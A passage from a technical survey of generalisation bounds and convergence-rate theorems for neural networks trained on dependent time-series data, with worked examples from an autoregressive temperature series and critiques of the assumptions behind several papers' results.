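Suppose the data come from a coin that turns over with probability 0.1 at each step, so that $\phi(b)=\frac12(0.8)^b$, and that $\kappa=1/18{,}000$. The difference is then about 0.002 if 35 examples are left out. Mohri and Rostamizadeh point out that all the earlier learning bounds they knew of, even those meant for time-series prediction, assumed the test point was independent of the training sample.

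They go from expected values to a high-probability bound by using the extension of McDiarmid's inequality for phi-mixing data that Do and colleagues later used. If they assume only beta-mixing, they must again split the data into blocks, which adds a mixing term to the bound.

They apply this theorem to support vector machines, kernel ridge regression and similar methods, in which an explicit penalty on the size of the solution guarantees stability. Deep networks have no such guarantee in general, so one would have to prove that the training procedure is stable, with $\kappa$ small compared with $1/b$, before the theorem gave a useful number. Gahtan and Bronstein suggest that stability analyses of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, might give tighter guarantees than their own, but they do not attempt one.

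### Online learning with a delay

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, derive bounds from a game that, like the ghost sample, exists only in the proof. At each step $t$, a player chooses a probability distribution over rules, then sees example $t$ and receives a penalty equal to the average of $\ell(w,Z_t)-L(w)$ over that distribution, where $\ell(w,Z_t)$ is the loss of rule $w$ on the example and $L(w)$ is its true error.

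The player's regret is the total cost paid minus the total cost that the output of the real training procedure would have incurred. The average cost of that output is its training error minus its true error, in other words the generalisation gap with the sign reversed. So

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{regret}}{n}-\text{average cost to the player}.$$

With i.i.d. data, each cost has mean zero given the past, because the player commits to a distribution before seeing the example, and standard inequalities then keep the average cost near zero. With dependent data, the player could exploit what recent examples reveal about the next one. Abélès and colleagues prevent this by imposing a delay, so that the choice at step $t$ may use only the examples up to step $t-d$. They assume that the expected loss of every rule at step $t$, given everything up to step $t-d$, is at most $\psi_d$ below its true error.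 For losses between 0 and 1 this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\text{regret}}{n}+\psi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The delay makes the game harder. A simple strategy is to rotate through $d$ copies of an ordinary online method, each handling every $d$-th example, so the regret behaves as if there were only $n/d$ examples. Using a standard method that reweights rules exponentially according to their costs gives a PAC-Bayes bound whose main term is about $\sqrt{2d\,\mathrm{KL}/n}$. With 18,000 examples and a delay of 77, a KL divergence of only 10 makes this term 0.29. The divergence is infinite for a single trained network under a continuous prior, so the bound applies to networks with some randomness in their weights.

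The dependence term $\psi_d$ appears only once in this bound, whereas blocking multiplies the beta coefficient by the number of blocks. The difference matters when mixing is slow. If $\psi_d$ falls like $d^{-2}$, the bound shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$, apart from the regret term. If the beta coefficients fall at the same rate, the spacing that Mohri and Rostamizadeh chose in 2008 gives a confidence term of order $n^{-5/16}$, which shrinks more slowly.

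The two assumptions are not equivalent, however. Abélès and colleagues describe theirs as somewhat weaker than beta-mixing, but, like phi-mixing, it has to hold for every possible past. In the temperature example, the rule that always predicts a value above the norm has a true error of one half, if error is the share of wrong predictions. For any $d$, its expected error $d$ steps after a sufficiently extreme warm hour is nearly zero, so $\psi_d$ never falls below one half. The high-probability bound therefore does not cover this case, although the series is beta-mixing. Their bound on the *expected* gap still holds with $\beta(d)$ in place of $\psi_d$, because the expectation averages over pasts.

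In another respect, the assumption is much less demanding than mixing because it concerns only the losses. If the losses consist of an independent part plus a small dependent disturbance, $\psi_d$ shrinks in proportion to the disturbance, while the mixing coefficients of the data need not shrink.

Abélès and colleagues extend the result to predictors that use the entire past, such as recurrent networks. This extension also requires the influence of old inputs to fade. If inputs more than $d/2$ steps old can change the loss by at most $b_{d/2}$, then $\psi_d$ becomes $2b_{d/2}$ plus a mixing term at distance $d/2$. A follow-up, *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024), extends the method from sequences to data whose dependence follows a graph.

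## Proofs of how fast deep networks converge on dependent data

Because a rule with a small generalisation gap can still forecast poorly, a second family of theorems bounds the excess risk itself and describes how fast it falls as the sample size $n$ grows. For squared error, the excess risk of a trained predictor $\hat f$ over the best possible one, the true regression function $f_0$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\hat f(X)-f_0(X)\big)^2.$$

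These theorems let the network grow with $n$ and leave their constants unspecified, so they give a rate of convergence and no numerical guarantee.

### Balancing approximation against estimation

A larger network can come closer to $f_0$, which lowers the approximation error, but its weights are harder to determine from limited data, which raises the estimation error. The best size depends on how smooth $f_0$ is. A function has Hölder smoothness $s$ if its derivatives exist up to order $k$, the largest whole number below $s$, and its order-$k$ derivatives change by at most $C d^{s-k}$ between points a distance $d$ apart, for some constant $C$. With $s=2$, for example, the first derivatives change at most in proportion to the distance.

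Leaving out logarithms, a suitable network with $W$ nonzero weights approximates such a function of $d$ inputs with a squared error of about $W^{-2s/d}$, and estimating the weights costs about $W/n$. The two are equal at $W=n^{d/(2s+d)}$, where each is

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Stone proved in 1982 that no method can achieve a faster rate for all functions of this smoothness from i.i.d. data, so the rate is called minimax optimal.

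The estimation error here shrinks like $1/n$, whereas the bounds on the generalisation gap shrank like $1/\sqrt n$. The temperature example shows why. On one observation, the loss of the rule $f_a$ minus the loss of the best rule is

$$(0.8-a)^2z^2+2(0.8-a)z\varepsilon.$$

Its mean is the excess risk, $e=(0.8-a)^2$, and the second term has variance $1.44e$, so comparing a rule with the best one is less noisy when the two are closer. Over $n$ independent observations, the average has a standard deviation of about $1.2\sqrt{e/n}$, which is smaller than $e$ once $e$ exceeds $1.44/n$.

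Convergence is much slower when the network has many inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. For $s=2$, the rate is $n^{-4/5}$ with one input and $n^{-1/9}$ with a window of 32 past values. Halving the error therefore takes 2.4 times as much data in the first case and 512 times as much in the second.

Networks can avoid it when $f_0$ is a composition of simpler functions, $f_0=g_q\circ\dots\circ g_0$, where each component of $g_i$ has smoothness $s_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, then achieve the following rate on i.i.d. data, up to a factor of $(\log n)^3$:

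$$r_n=\max_i\, n^{-2s_i^*/(2s_i^*+t_i)},\qquad s_i^*=s_i\prod_{l>i}\min(s_l,1).$$

The product lowers the smoothness of an inner function when a rough function acts on its output. Suppose the next temperature depends on the last 32 temperatures only through two weighted averages, combined by a function with smoothness 2. The averages are linear, and so arbitrarily smooth, which means the two-variable combining function determines the rate. That rate is $n^{-2/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/9}$ for a general function of 32 variables with the same smoothness.

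### Ma and Safikhani's extension to time series

Ma and Safikhani (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Deep Neural Networks for Temporally Dependent Observations*, extended Schmidt-Hieber's theorem to dependent data. Their model is $Y_t=f_0(X_t)+\varepsilon_t$, with $f_0$ a composition of the kind just described. They make three assumptions:

- The noise terms are independent of each other, with mean zero, equal variance and tails no heavier than those of an exponential distribution.
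- The inputs form a stationary process whose alpha-mixing coefficients decay exponentially.
- Each $\varepsilon_t$ is independent of the current and past inputs.

The third assumption is that the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero given everything observed before it. The noise can still influence later inputs, as it does in an autoregression, where today's noise is part of tomorrow's input.

The networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and about $n r_n\log n$ of them are nonzero. The depth must be at least of order $\log n$. For a network that comes close enough to the lowest training error in this class, the excess risk on an input independent of the training series is at most a constant times

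$$r_n(\log n)^7.$$

The exponent of $n$ is the same as for i.i.d. data, but dependence introduces an extra factor of $(\log n)^4$. If training stops with an error well above the minimum, the theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the excess risk that are both of the same order as the gap between that error and the minimum.

Ma and Safikhani's theorem covers only functions defined on a bounded box, so it does not apply to a series that eventually leaves any bounded region. This excludes an example they give, nonlinear autoregressions with bounded $f_0$ and noise that can take any real value. It also excludes the Gaussian AR(1) process, unless one clips it.

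Their second theorem concerns linear series with infinitely long memory, $X_t=\sum_{i\ge1}c_iX_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t$. It also assumes that $|X_t|$ never exceeds a constant and that $\sum_i(1+i)^{\alpha}|c_i|$ is finite for some $\alpha>0$. The network's input is only the last $d$ values, and leaving out the older ones changes the forecast by at most a constant times $d^{-\alpha}$. With $d$ of order $n^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, the excess risk is at most of order $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}(\log n)^5$ times the depth.

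The result looks like a trade-off between memory and speed, but exponential mixing removes most of it. In a bounded series the covariance at distance $k$ is at most a constant times the alpha-mixing coefficient, so it must decay exponentially too. If the $c_i$ are positive, the covariance at distance $k$ is at least the noise variance times $c_k$, so the coefficients also decay exponentially. The same conclusion holds for coefficients of either sign. The sum is then finite for every $\alpha$, and the rate can be brought as close to $1/n$ as one likes. The power-law coefficients for which $\alpha$ would matter violate the mixing assumption. (Slowly decaying dependence needs other proofs.)

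### What a few logarithms cost

Authors usually describe a rate like Ma and Safikhani's as optimal up to a logarithmic factor. At $n=6{,}400$, $\log n$ is 8.76 and $(\log n)^4$ is about 5,900.

In the easy case of one input and $s=2$, with the unknown constant set to 1, the i.i.d. bound, $n^{-4/5}(\log n)^3$, is 0.61 at this sample size, and the bound for dependent data is about 3,600. If $f_0$ and the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the squared difference between them cannot exceed 4, so the second bound is vacuous. The i.i.d. bound falls below 1 at about 2,000 observations, while the bound for dependent data requires about 7.6 trillion, or some 870 million years of hourly readings.

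The true constant could be smaller or larger, and an upper bound of 3,600 does not mean that the network learns slowly. But a theorem of this type gives almost no information about a series of realistic length. It shows that mixing does not change the exponent of $n$. The question for practice is how much of the $(\log n)^4$ factor comes from the data and how much from the proof. A later section covers Ma and Safikhani's simulations.

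### One inequality for many kinds of dependence

Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, answer part of this question by isolating the one place where dependence enters. They consider any function $g$ of a single example with mean zero, variance at most $v$ and absolute value at most $A$, and assume that its average $\bar g_n$ over the $n$ examples satisfies, for every $u>0$,

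$$P(\bar g_n\ge u)\le C\exp\left(-\varphi(n)\,\frac{u^2}{c_1v+c_2Au}\right).$$

For i.i.d. data this is Bernstein's inequality with $\varphi(n)=n$. It improves on Hoeffding's inequality when the variance is small, as it is for rules close to the best one. The rest of the proof is the same as for independent data, with $\varphi(n)$ in place of $n$. Kengne and Wade take the values of $\varphi(n)$ from existing inequalities. The last column below omits all constants.

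| Dependence | $\varphi(n)$ | At $n=18{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (i.i.d.) | $n$ | 18,000 |
| Phi-mixing | $n$ | 18,000 |
| Alpha-mixing, coefficients like $e^{-bk}$ or smaller | $n/(\log n)^2$ | 187 |
| Alpha-mixing, coefficients like $e^{-bk^{\varrho}}$ | $n^{\varrho/(\varrho+1)}$ | 26 (for $\varrho=1/2$) |
| C-mixing, coefficients like $e^{-bk^{\varrho}}$ | $n/(\log n)^{2/\varrho}$ | 187 (for $\varrho=1$) |
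| C-mixing, coefficients like $k^{-\varrho}$ | $n^{(\varrho-2)/(\varrho+1)}$ | 134 (for $\varrho=5$) |

(C-mixing tests dependence only through a chosen class of functions of the future, such as smooth ones.)

Under exponential alpha-mixing, dependence now adds at most two extra factors of $\log n$ instead of four. For one input and $s=2$, $n^{-4/5}(\log n)^5$ is 47 at 6,400 observations, with the constant again set to 1.

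Phi-mixing dependence loosens the bound through the constant $c_1$, although the row for phi-mixing suggests that it has no effect. This constant is $32\sum_k\sqrt{\phi(k)}$, compared with 2 for i.i.d. data. For a coin that turns over with probability 0.1 at each step, $c_1$ is 96 times as large as for i.i.d. data, so 18,000 tosses count as about 188 independent tosses in the variance term. For estimating the share of heads, they are equivalent to 2,000 independent tosses.

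The formulas can also mislead in the other direction. For ordinary exponential alpha-mixing, the effective sample size in Kengne and Wade (2024) is of order $\sqrt n$, which is far smaller than $n/(\log n)^2$ for large $n$. At 6,400 observations, however, the two expressions are nearly equal, at 80 and 83. With the 2024 paper's constants included, 18,000 values of the AR(1) series at $\rho=0.8$ have an effective sample size of 22.

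The general theorem of 2025 is also stated too broadly. It gives the rate $n^{-s/(s+d)}$ for losses that change at most in proportion to the change in the forecast, including the absolute error. When $s$ is larger than $d$, this rate is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and cannot hold uniformly over distributions. Suppose $Y$ is 1 or −1, and the probability of 1 is either $\frac12+\delta$ or $\frac12-\delta$, with $\delta=1/(4\sqrt n)$. Under the absolute error, the best forecast is a constant in both cases, so it meets any smoothness condition. But $n$ independent observations are not enough to tell the cases apart reliably, and choosing the wrong constant gives an excess risk of $1/\sqrt n$.

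The missing assumption is that the expected loss rises at least quadratically as the forecast moves away from the best one. The logistic loss, which is common in classification, has this property when forecasts are bounded. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, has it when enough of the noise falls in the quadratic part. The objection does not apply to these losses, for which Kengne and Wade's rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors.

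Alquier and Kengne (2025) proved that ReLU networks achieve the minimax rate for squared error on data from Markov chains, according to the literature review in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*. They used PAC-Bayes bounds, as Karagulyan and Alquier did for the generalisation gap.

### Unknown smoothness, changing series and unbounded inputs

The network sizes in these theorems depend on $s$, which nobody knows in practice. Kurisu, Fukami and Koike (2022), in *Adaptive deep learning for nonlinear time series models*, avoid this by adding a penalty to the training error. One version charges

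$$\lambda\min(|\theta|/\tau,\,1)$$

for each weight $\theta$, so a weight well away from zero costs $\lambda$ and a weight of exactly zero costs nothing. Since each weight adds about $1/n$ to the estimation error, a $\lambda$ slightly above $1/n$ makes the penalised training error imitate the true balance. The minimiser then adapts to the smoothness of $f_0$ without knowing it.

This works even for discontinuous functions, such as a threshold autoregression in which $\rho$ is 0.8 below some temperature and 0.3 above it. A small network can represent such a rule almost exactly, and the error falls like $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors. Kurisu and colleagues also prove lower bounds for several classes of nonlinear autoregression, which show that their rates are optimal for dependent data too, up to logarithmic factors.

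The penalty is hard to use as the theory prescribes. In Kengne and Wade's version of the theorem, $\tau$ must be below about $10^{-26}$ for a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, even if all weights lie between −1 and 1. The penalty is flat beyond $\tau$, so its gradient would be zero at practically any weight, and gradient descent could not use it.

Kurisu and colleagues also drop stationarity, so the distribution of the series may change over time. They still assume exponential beta-mixing and fresh noise, whose variance may depend on the input. If the rule changes slowly, time can be added as an input, expressed as a fraction of the training period. The mixing condition still excludes random walks. In a Gaussian random walk, the correlation between steps $t$ and $t+k$ is $\sqrt{t/(t+k)}$, which tends to 1 as $t$ grows, so no fixed gap $k$ keeps the dependence weak throughout the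 series. The series may take any values, but the theorem bounds the error only on inputs in the unit cube.

*Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (Brown, 2026) removes that last restriction and the limits on the size and number of nonzero weights. Earlier proofs needed those limits because they covered the class of networks with finitely many small balls, which is impossible when the weights can be arbitrarily large. Brown instead measures capacity by the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions, which stays finite however large the weights are.

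For unbounded data, Brown restricts the analysis to a box whose sides grow like $\log n$ and bounds the contribution of data outside it. This requires tails no heavier than Gaussian and a function $f_0$ that grows no faster than linearly. The Gaussian temperature series with $f_0(z)=0.8z$ satisfies both conditions without clipping. The series may also start from an arbitrary state, such as an unusually cold hour, and settle towards its long-run distribution.

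The core of the bound, which holds with high probability, is

$$\frac an\big[\operatorname{Pdim}\cdot\log n+\delta\big]+\text{(approximation error)}^2+\theta_n,$$

apart from constants, powers of $\log n$ and a small term for the tails. Here $a$ is the length of a block, Pdim is the pseudo-dimension, $\delta$ sets the confidence level and $\theta_n$ is the amount by which training misses the lowest possible training error. As in other blocking proofs, the sample counts as $n/a$ blocks. For bounded inputs the final rate is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}(\log n)^8$. For unbounded ones there is a further power of $\log n$ that depends on the number of inputs, and with 32 inputs and $s=2$ that power is about 14. Brown's theorem thus has the most realistic assumptions and, at realistic sample sizes, one of the largest bounds. It also covers logistic regression, the estimation of quantiles and a class of convolutional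 networks.

### Test data from a different distribution

Under covariate shift, the training and test inputs follow different distributions, but the relation between input and target stays the same. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (Kengne and Mossa Ockegna, 2026) extends the framework of the effective number $\varphi(n)$ to this case, for the Huber loss and for quantiles.

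The simplest version takes one step to prove. If the density of the test inputs is never more than $\Gamma$ times that of the training inputs, the squared error on test inputs is at most $\Gamma$ times the squared error on training inputs. Suppose the scaled temperatures follow a bell curve limited to three standard deviations either side of the norm, and the test period is one standard deviation warmer. The density ratio is then highest at the warm end, where it is about 12, so the bound is about 12 times as large but shrinks at the same rate.

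When the ratio is unbounded but has finite moments, Kengne and Mossa Ockegna weight each training loss by a truncated version of the ratio, which keeps the optimal rate if all moments are finite. If the ratio is unknown, one network estimates it and a second uses the estimate.

### Reinforcement learning and a slower rate

*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action in each state. The agent stores its experience in a buffer and updates the network by fitting it to a sample from that buffer. Each update is therefore a regression on dependent data, although earlier analyses treated the samples as independent.

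These proofs assume tau-mixing, a weak condition that measures how far the past can shift the expected value of functions of the future that vary slowly, averaged over pasts. Some simple processes are tau-mixing but not alpha-mixing. Let $z_{t+1}=(z_t+b_{t+1})/2$, where each $b_t$ is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The binary digits of $z_t$ are all the past tosses in reverse order, so the present value determines the entire past, and the alpha-mixing coefficient stays at ¼ instead of falling to zero. But the effect of an old toss on the present value halves with every step, so the tau-mixing coefficients decay exponentially.

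Halgryn and colleagues find that the error of the learned values falls like $n^{-s/(2s+2d)}$ for dependent data, compared with $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ for independent data, where $s$ and $d$ describe the hardest part of the target function. With $s=2$ and $d=4$, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of 16 times. They attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size.

Their proof suggests another cause, because its effective sample size is of order $n/\log n$, which cannot change the exponent. The exponent changes because the estimation error depends on the square of the logarithm of the number of balls needed to cover the class, which makes the error of order $W^2/n$ instead of $W/n$. Balancing $W^2/n$ against $W^{-2s/d}$ gives the slower rate. They prove no matching lower bound, and Kurisu and colleagues keep the i.i.d. exponent for regression under exponential beta-mixing.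 The slower rate is therefore probably a product of the proof, at least when the agent's experience is beta-mixing.

The theorem also requires the sampler to keep the stored order and avoid duplicates, which the standard sampler does not. In experiments on three small control problems, Halgryn and colleagues drew contiguous stretches from the buffer and found that dependence within each sample faded roughly exponentially, even where it faded slowly in the agent's experience.

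### A network trained by gradient descent

The theorems so far concern a network that minimises the training error over its class, or nearly does. Nobody can compute such a network in general, because the training error is not convex in the weights and gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Ma and Safikhani, as well as Brown, include in their bounds the gap between the training error reached and the minimum, but they do not show that any training method makes this gap small.

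In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer analyse the network that gradient descent actually produces. They assume bounded inputs, targets with Gaussian-like tails, a regression function with smoothness $s$ and exponential beta-mixing. The examples must all have the same distribution, but the noise need not be fresh, so errors that persist from one hour to the next are allowed. After a stated number of steps from a random start, the excess risk is at most of order

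$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)+\eta}$$

for any $\eta>0$, with a constant that depends on $\eta$. This matches what Kohler had proved for i.i.d. data.

The network is a weighted sum of $K$ small networks that process the same input and share no weights. The depth and width of each small network depend only on $s$ and $d$. The inner weights start at random values and the output weights start at zero, so the initial forecast is zero for every input. Gradient descent on the full training set then adjusts all the weights.

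The proof relies on luck in the random start. If $K$ is large enough, many of the small networks begin with inner weights close to those that a good approximation of $f_0$ would need. A good forecast can then spread its output weights thinly over these lucky networks, so there is a good set of weights $w^*$ very close to the starting point $w_0$. Near the start, the network is almost a linear function of its weights, and the training error is almost convex. After $t$ steps of size $\lambda$, the training error $F$ satisfies

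$$F(w_t)\le F(w^*)+\Big(5\kappa C+\frac{1}{2\lambda t}\Big)\|w^*-w_0\|^2+\frac{F(w_0)}{t},$$

where $\kappa$ bounds the targets and $C$ measures how far the network departs from linearity. Because the small networks share no weights, $C$ does not grow with their number. Gradient descent therefore does almost as well as $w^*$, even if it ends up somewhere else.

This argument holds for any training set with bounded values, whether or not the data are dependent. Dependence matters only when the proof compares training error with true error, and blocking handles it there. An analysis of gradient descent for i.i.d. data can therefore carry over to time series once a blocking bound is available for the class.

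The network is very different from those used in practice. The relevant inner weights stay close to their random starting values, and according to the paper, training them is unimportant in this line of work. One related paper does not train them at all. The method amounts to choosing from a very large set of random functions, whereas practical networks owe much of their success to learning useful inner representations.

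The stock has to be enormous because all the inner weights of a small network must be right at once. For one input and $s=2$, the condition on $K$ counts 1,404 inner weights and in effect requires each to be within about $n^{-2.7}$ of its target. Together with some smaller terms, this requires $K$ to grow faster than $n^{3{,}809}$, which for 18,000 observations has more than 16,000 digits. The number of training steps is of order $K^{3/2}/\log n$. No computer could store or train such a network, even though $K$ and the number of steps are polynomial in $n$, as the authors say.

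The theorem does not give the faster rates for compositions, so with a window of 32 values and $s=2$, it gives only the rate $n^{-1/9}$ for the trained network. Even for i.i.d. data, nobody has shown that gradient descent achieves the faster rates without exponential growth in the network size or the number of steps.

The one exception is when the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension $d^*$ within the $d$-dimensional space, in which case $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the rate. This could help with images or other inputs determined by a few underlying quantities. It does not help with windows of a series like the temperatures, because the new noise in each value spreads the windows out in all 32 directions.

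### Where the test point comes from

These theorems all bound stationary risk, or its counterpart for a changing series, because they measure error on inputs independent of the training series. Ma and Safikhani use a single independent input, and Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer explicitly assume this independence. Kurisu and colleagues use an independent copy of the whole input series, Brown averages over the distribution of the input at each time, and Kengne and Wade use a fresh draw from the stationary distribution.

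This restriction is easy to overlook when a series changes over time. Brown averages the error over the distributions that occurred during the training period, as do Kurisu and colleagues. If the series keeps drifting, next year's inputs come from a distribution that is not in the average. When time is one of the inputs, future inputs also lie outside the unit cube, because time runs from 0 to 1 over the training period.

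Kurisu and colleagues do offer a link to forecasting the same series. If all inputs have the same distribution, and $f_0$ and the network are bounded by $F$, they bound the expected squared error $s$ examples after the end of the record (here $s$ is a number of steps) by

$$R+4F^2\beta(s),$$

where $R$ is the error on an independent input. They state this for the conditional risk given the observed record. But $\beta(s)$ and $R$ are both averages over possible records, so the inequality holds only on average and can fail after an unusual one.

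The bound is also trivial for the near future. With windows of 32 values, the next 32 inputs overlap with the record, so $\beta(s)$ is 1. For the AR(1) series at $\rho=0.8$, the added term falls to about $0.006F^2$ at the 56th input.

| Work | Dependence | Stationarity | Boundedness | Sparsity | Training method | Test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Safikhani | Exponential alpha-mixing | Required | Bounded inputs | Required | Near-minimiser of training error | Independent draw |
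| Kurisu and colleagues | Exponential beta-mixing | Not required | Error measured on the unit cube | Constraint or penalty | Minimiser, with or without penalty | Independent copy of the input series |
| Kengne and Wade (2025) | Phi-, alpha- or C-mixing | Required | Bounded inputs | Constraint or penalty | Minimiser, with or without penalty | Independent draw |
| Brown | Beta-mixing | Not required | Gaussian-like tails | None | Near-minimiser of training error | Independent draws, one for each training time |
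| Kengne and Mossa Ockegna | Phi-, alpha- or C-mixing | Required | Bounded inputs | Penalty | Minimiser with penalty | Independent draw from a shifted distribution |
| Halgryn and colleagues | Exponential tau-mixing | Required | Bounded states and rewards | None, but bounded weights | Minimiser at each update | Independent draw from a reference distribution |
| *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* | Exponential beta-mixing | Identically distributed examples | Bounded inputs | None | Gradient descent | Independent draw |

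## Proofs that dependence need not shrink the sample

In the theorems so far, dependence weakens the bounds by reducing the effective sample size, adding logarithmic factors or worsening the exponent. Part of this loss is unavoidable for some learning problems, but for others it comes entirely from the proof. The temperature series contains an example of each.

### Two fits to one series

Suppose a forecaster has $N$ pairs of consecutive temperatures $(z_t,z_{t+1})$ and fits two kinds of rule by least squares. One kind forecasts the same constant every hour. The best constant is 0, and the least-squares estimate is the average of the recorded temperatures, so the excess risk over the best constant is the square of that average. At $\rho=0.8$ its expected value is about $9/N$, nine times the value for independent temperatures.

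The other kind is the rule $f_a(z)=az$. Least squares picks $\hat a=\sum_t z_tz_{t+1}/\sum_t z_t^2$, and substituting $z_{t+1}=\rho z_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$ gives

$$\hat a-\rho=\frac{\sum_t z_t\varepsilon_{t+1}}{\sum_t z_t^2}.$$

The terms in the numerator are uncorrelated. For $s<t$, the product of $z_s\varepsilon_{s+1}$ and $z_t\varepsilon_{t+1}$ contains $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, which has mean zero and is independent of the other three factors, so the expected value of the product is zero. Each term has variance $\sigma^2=1-\rho^2$, and the sum has variance $N\sigma^2$, exactly as for independent pairs. In a long series the denominator is close to $N$. Since the temperatures have variance 1, the expected excess risk is

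$$\mathbb{E}(\hat a-\rho)^2\approx\frac{N\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Fixing the noise variance and varying $\rho$ instead changes the variance of the temperatures, but that variance cancels and the answer is still $\sigma^2/N$.

The error of the best constant forecast is the temperature itself, so the error stays nearly the same for hours during a warm spell. The error of the best next-hour forecast is $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, which is fresh noise each hour, meaning that its mean is zero given everything observed before it.

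Dependence still affects the denominator. For averaging squares, 4,096 temperatures are worth 899 independent ones at $\rho=0.8$ and only 41 at $\rho=0.99$, so the average of $z_t^2$ typically differs from 1 by about 5% in the first case and 22% in the second. The error in $\hat a$ changes by a similar percentage, and the effect fades as the series grows. A proof only needs to rule out a denominator that is too small, since a large one makes $\hat a$ more accurate.

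### Linear systems that mix slowly or never

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, turned this calculation into a theorem for linear systems with many variables, $X_{t+1}=AX_t+\eta_t$, observed along a single path. With one variable and confidence $1-\delta$, the error of the least-squares coefficient is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-|\rho|)\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

as long as $|\rho|$ is not within about $\log(1/\delta)/N$ of 1. They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

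The error *falls* as $\rho$ approaches 1. In the temperature example with 4,095 pairs, the standard error of $\hat a$ is 0.0094 at $\rho=0.8$ and 0.0022 at $\rho=0.99$. Dependence takes about 22 times as long to fade in the second case, so any bound that divides the sample by a mixing time gets worse just as estimation becomes easier. The coefficient becomes easier to estimate because past noise accumulates in $z_t$, which makes the signal $\rho z_t$ larger relative to the new noise. (For forecasting, larger values of $z_t$ also magnify any error in the coefficient, so the two effects cancel and leave $\sigma^2/N$.)

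The theorem also covers a random walk, which has $\rho=1$ and never mixes, with an error of order $\log(1/\delta)/N$. The proof starts from an arbitrary current state rather than comparing the series with an independent one. It shows that the noise of the next $2k$ steps spreads the values in every direction by at least a known amount. The denominator is therefore unlikely to be small, even if the average of the squares never converges.

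*Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) shows that dependence also need not shrink the sample when a linear system's next value depends on a window of the last $p$ values. A standard mixing argument would multiply the error by the larger of $p$ and $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 32 for a window of 32 temperatures at $\rho=0.8$. The paper proves a rate whose constant does not depend on this factor, so the overlap between windows, which lengthened the blocks in earlier proofs, does not inflate the error bound.

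### Larger classes and the burn-in

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extend the argument beyond linear rules. They assume that the problem is realisable and that $Y_t=f_0(X_t)+W_t$, with fresh noise $W_t$. They bound the expected excess risk of least squares, measured on an independent copy of the input series.

Let $g=\hat f-f_0$ be the difference between the fitted rule and the true one. Since $f_0$ is in the class, the training error of $\hat f$ is at most that of $f_0$, so $\sum_t(W_t-g(X_t))^2\le\sum_tW_t^2$. Expanding the square gives

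$$\frac1n\sum_t g(X_t)^2\le\frac2n\sum_tW_tg(X_t).$$

Doubling both sides and moving one copy of the left-hand side across bounds the average of $g(X_t)^2$ by

$$M_n=\sup_g\frac1n\sum_t\big[4W_tg(X_t)-g(X_t)^2\big],$$

where $g$ now ranges over the differences between $f_0$ and all rules in the class. Because the noise is fresh, $M_n$ obeys the same bounds as for independent data. For the rules $f_a$ it is about $4\sigma^2/n$.

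The remaining step is to show that a rule far from $f_0$ on average is also far from it on the observed inputs. Ziemann and Tu prove that, with high probability, the average of $g(X_t)^2$ over the sample is at least one eighth of its expected value for every rule not very close to $f_0$. This lower bound is enough, for the same reason that a large denominator caused no problem above.

This step can fail if two rules differ only on rare inputs. Ziemann and Tu exclude such cases with a condition called hypercontractivity, which in its strongest form is

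$$\mathbb{E}\,g(X)^4\le C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,g(X)^2\big)^2$$

for all differences $g$ and one constant $C$. For linear rules and Gaussian temperatures, $C=3$. But if two rules differ by 1 on one input in a million and agree elsewhere, $C$ must be at least a million, and a sample can easily miss the difference. Dependence makes this worse because visits to a rare region tend to come in clusters.

Under this condition, the excess risk is at most

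$$8\,\mathbb{E}M_n+r^2+B^2N_r\exp\left(-\frac{n}{8CG}\right).$$

Here $r$ is a distance chosen in the proof, $N_r$ is the number of functions needed to cover the differences $g$ of size $r$, and $B$ bounds the differences. Only $G$ measures dependence. It is 1 for independent inputs and stays below a constant for phi-mixing inputs with exponential decay. The dependence appears only in a term that shrinks exponentially. Once the sample size reaches a threshold called the burn-in, that term is negligible and the bound is the same as for independent data.

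For the rules $f_a$, the main term is $32\sigma^2/n$. This is 32 times the exact value, but the factor does not depend on $\rho$.

The burn-in can be long. Suppose the input is the visible side of a coin that turns over with probability 0.1 at each step, and the target is a function of that side plus fresh noise. Then $C=2$ and $G$ is about 90, so the exponential is $e^{-n/1435}$. With about ten functions in the cover and $B=1$, the last term falls below $1/n$ only after about 17,000 steps. Yet least squares here averages the targets for each side, which works well after a few hundred steps.

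Unlike the theorem for linear systems, this one still needs some mixing, though polynomial decay of the phi-mixing coefficients can be enough. The Gaussian AR(1) process is not phi-mixing, so for Gaussian systems Ziemann and Tu first clip the noise at a level it almost never exceeds.

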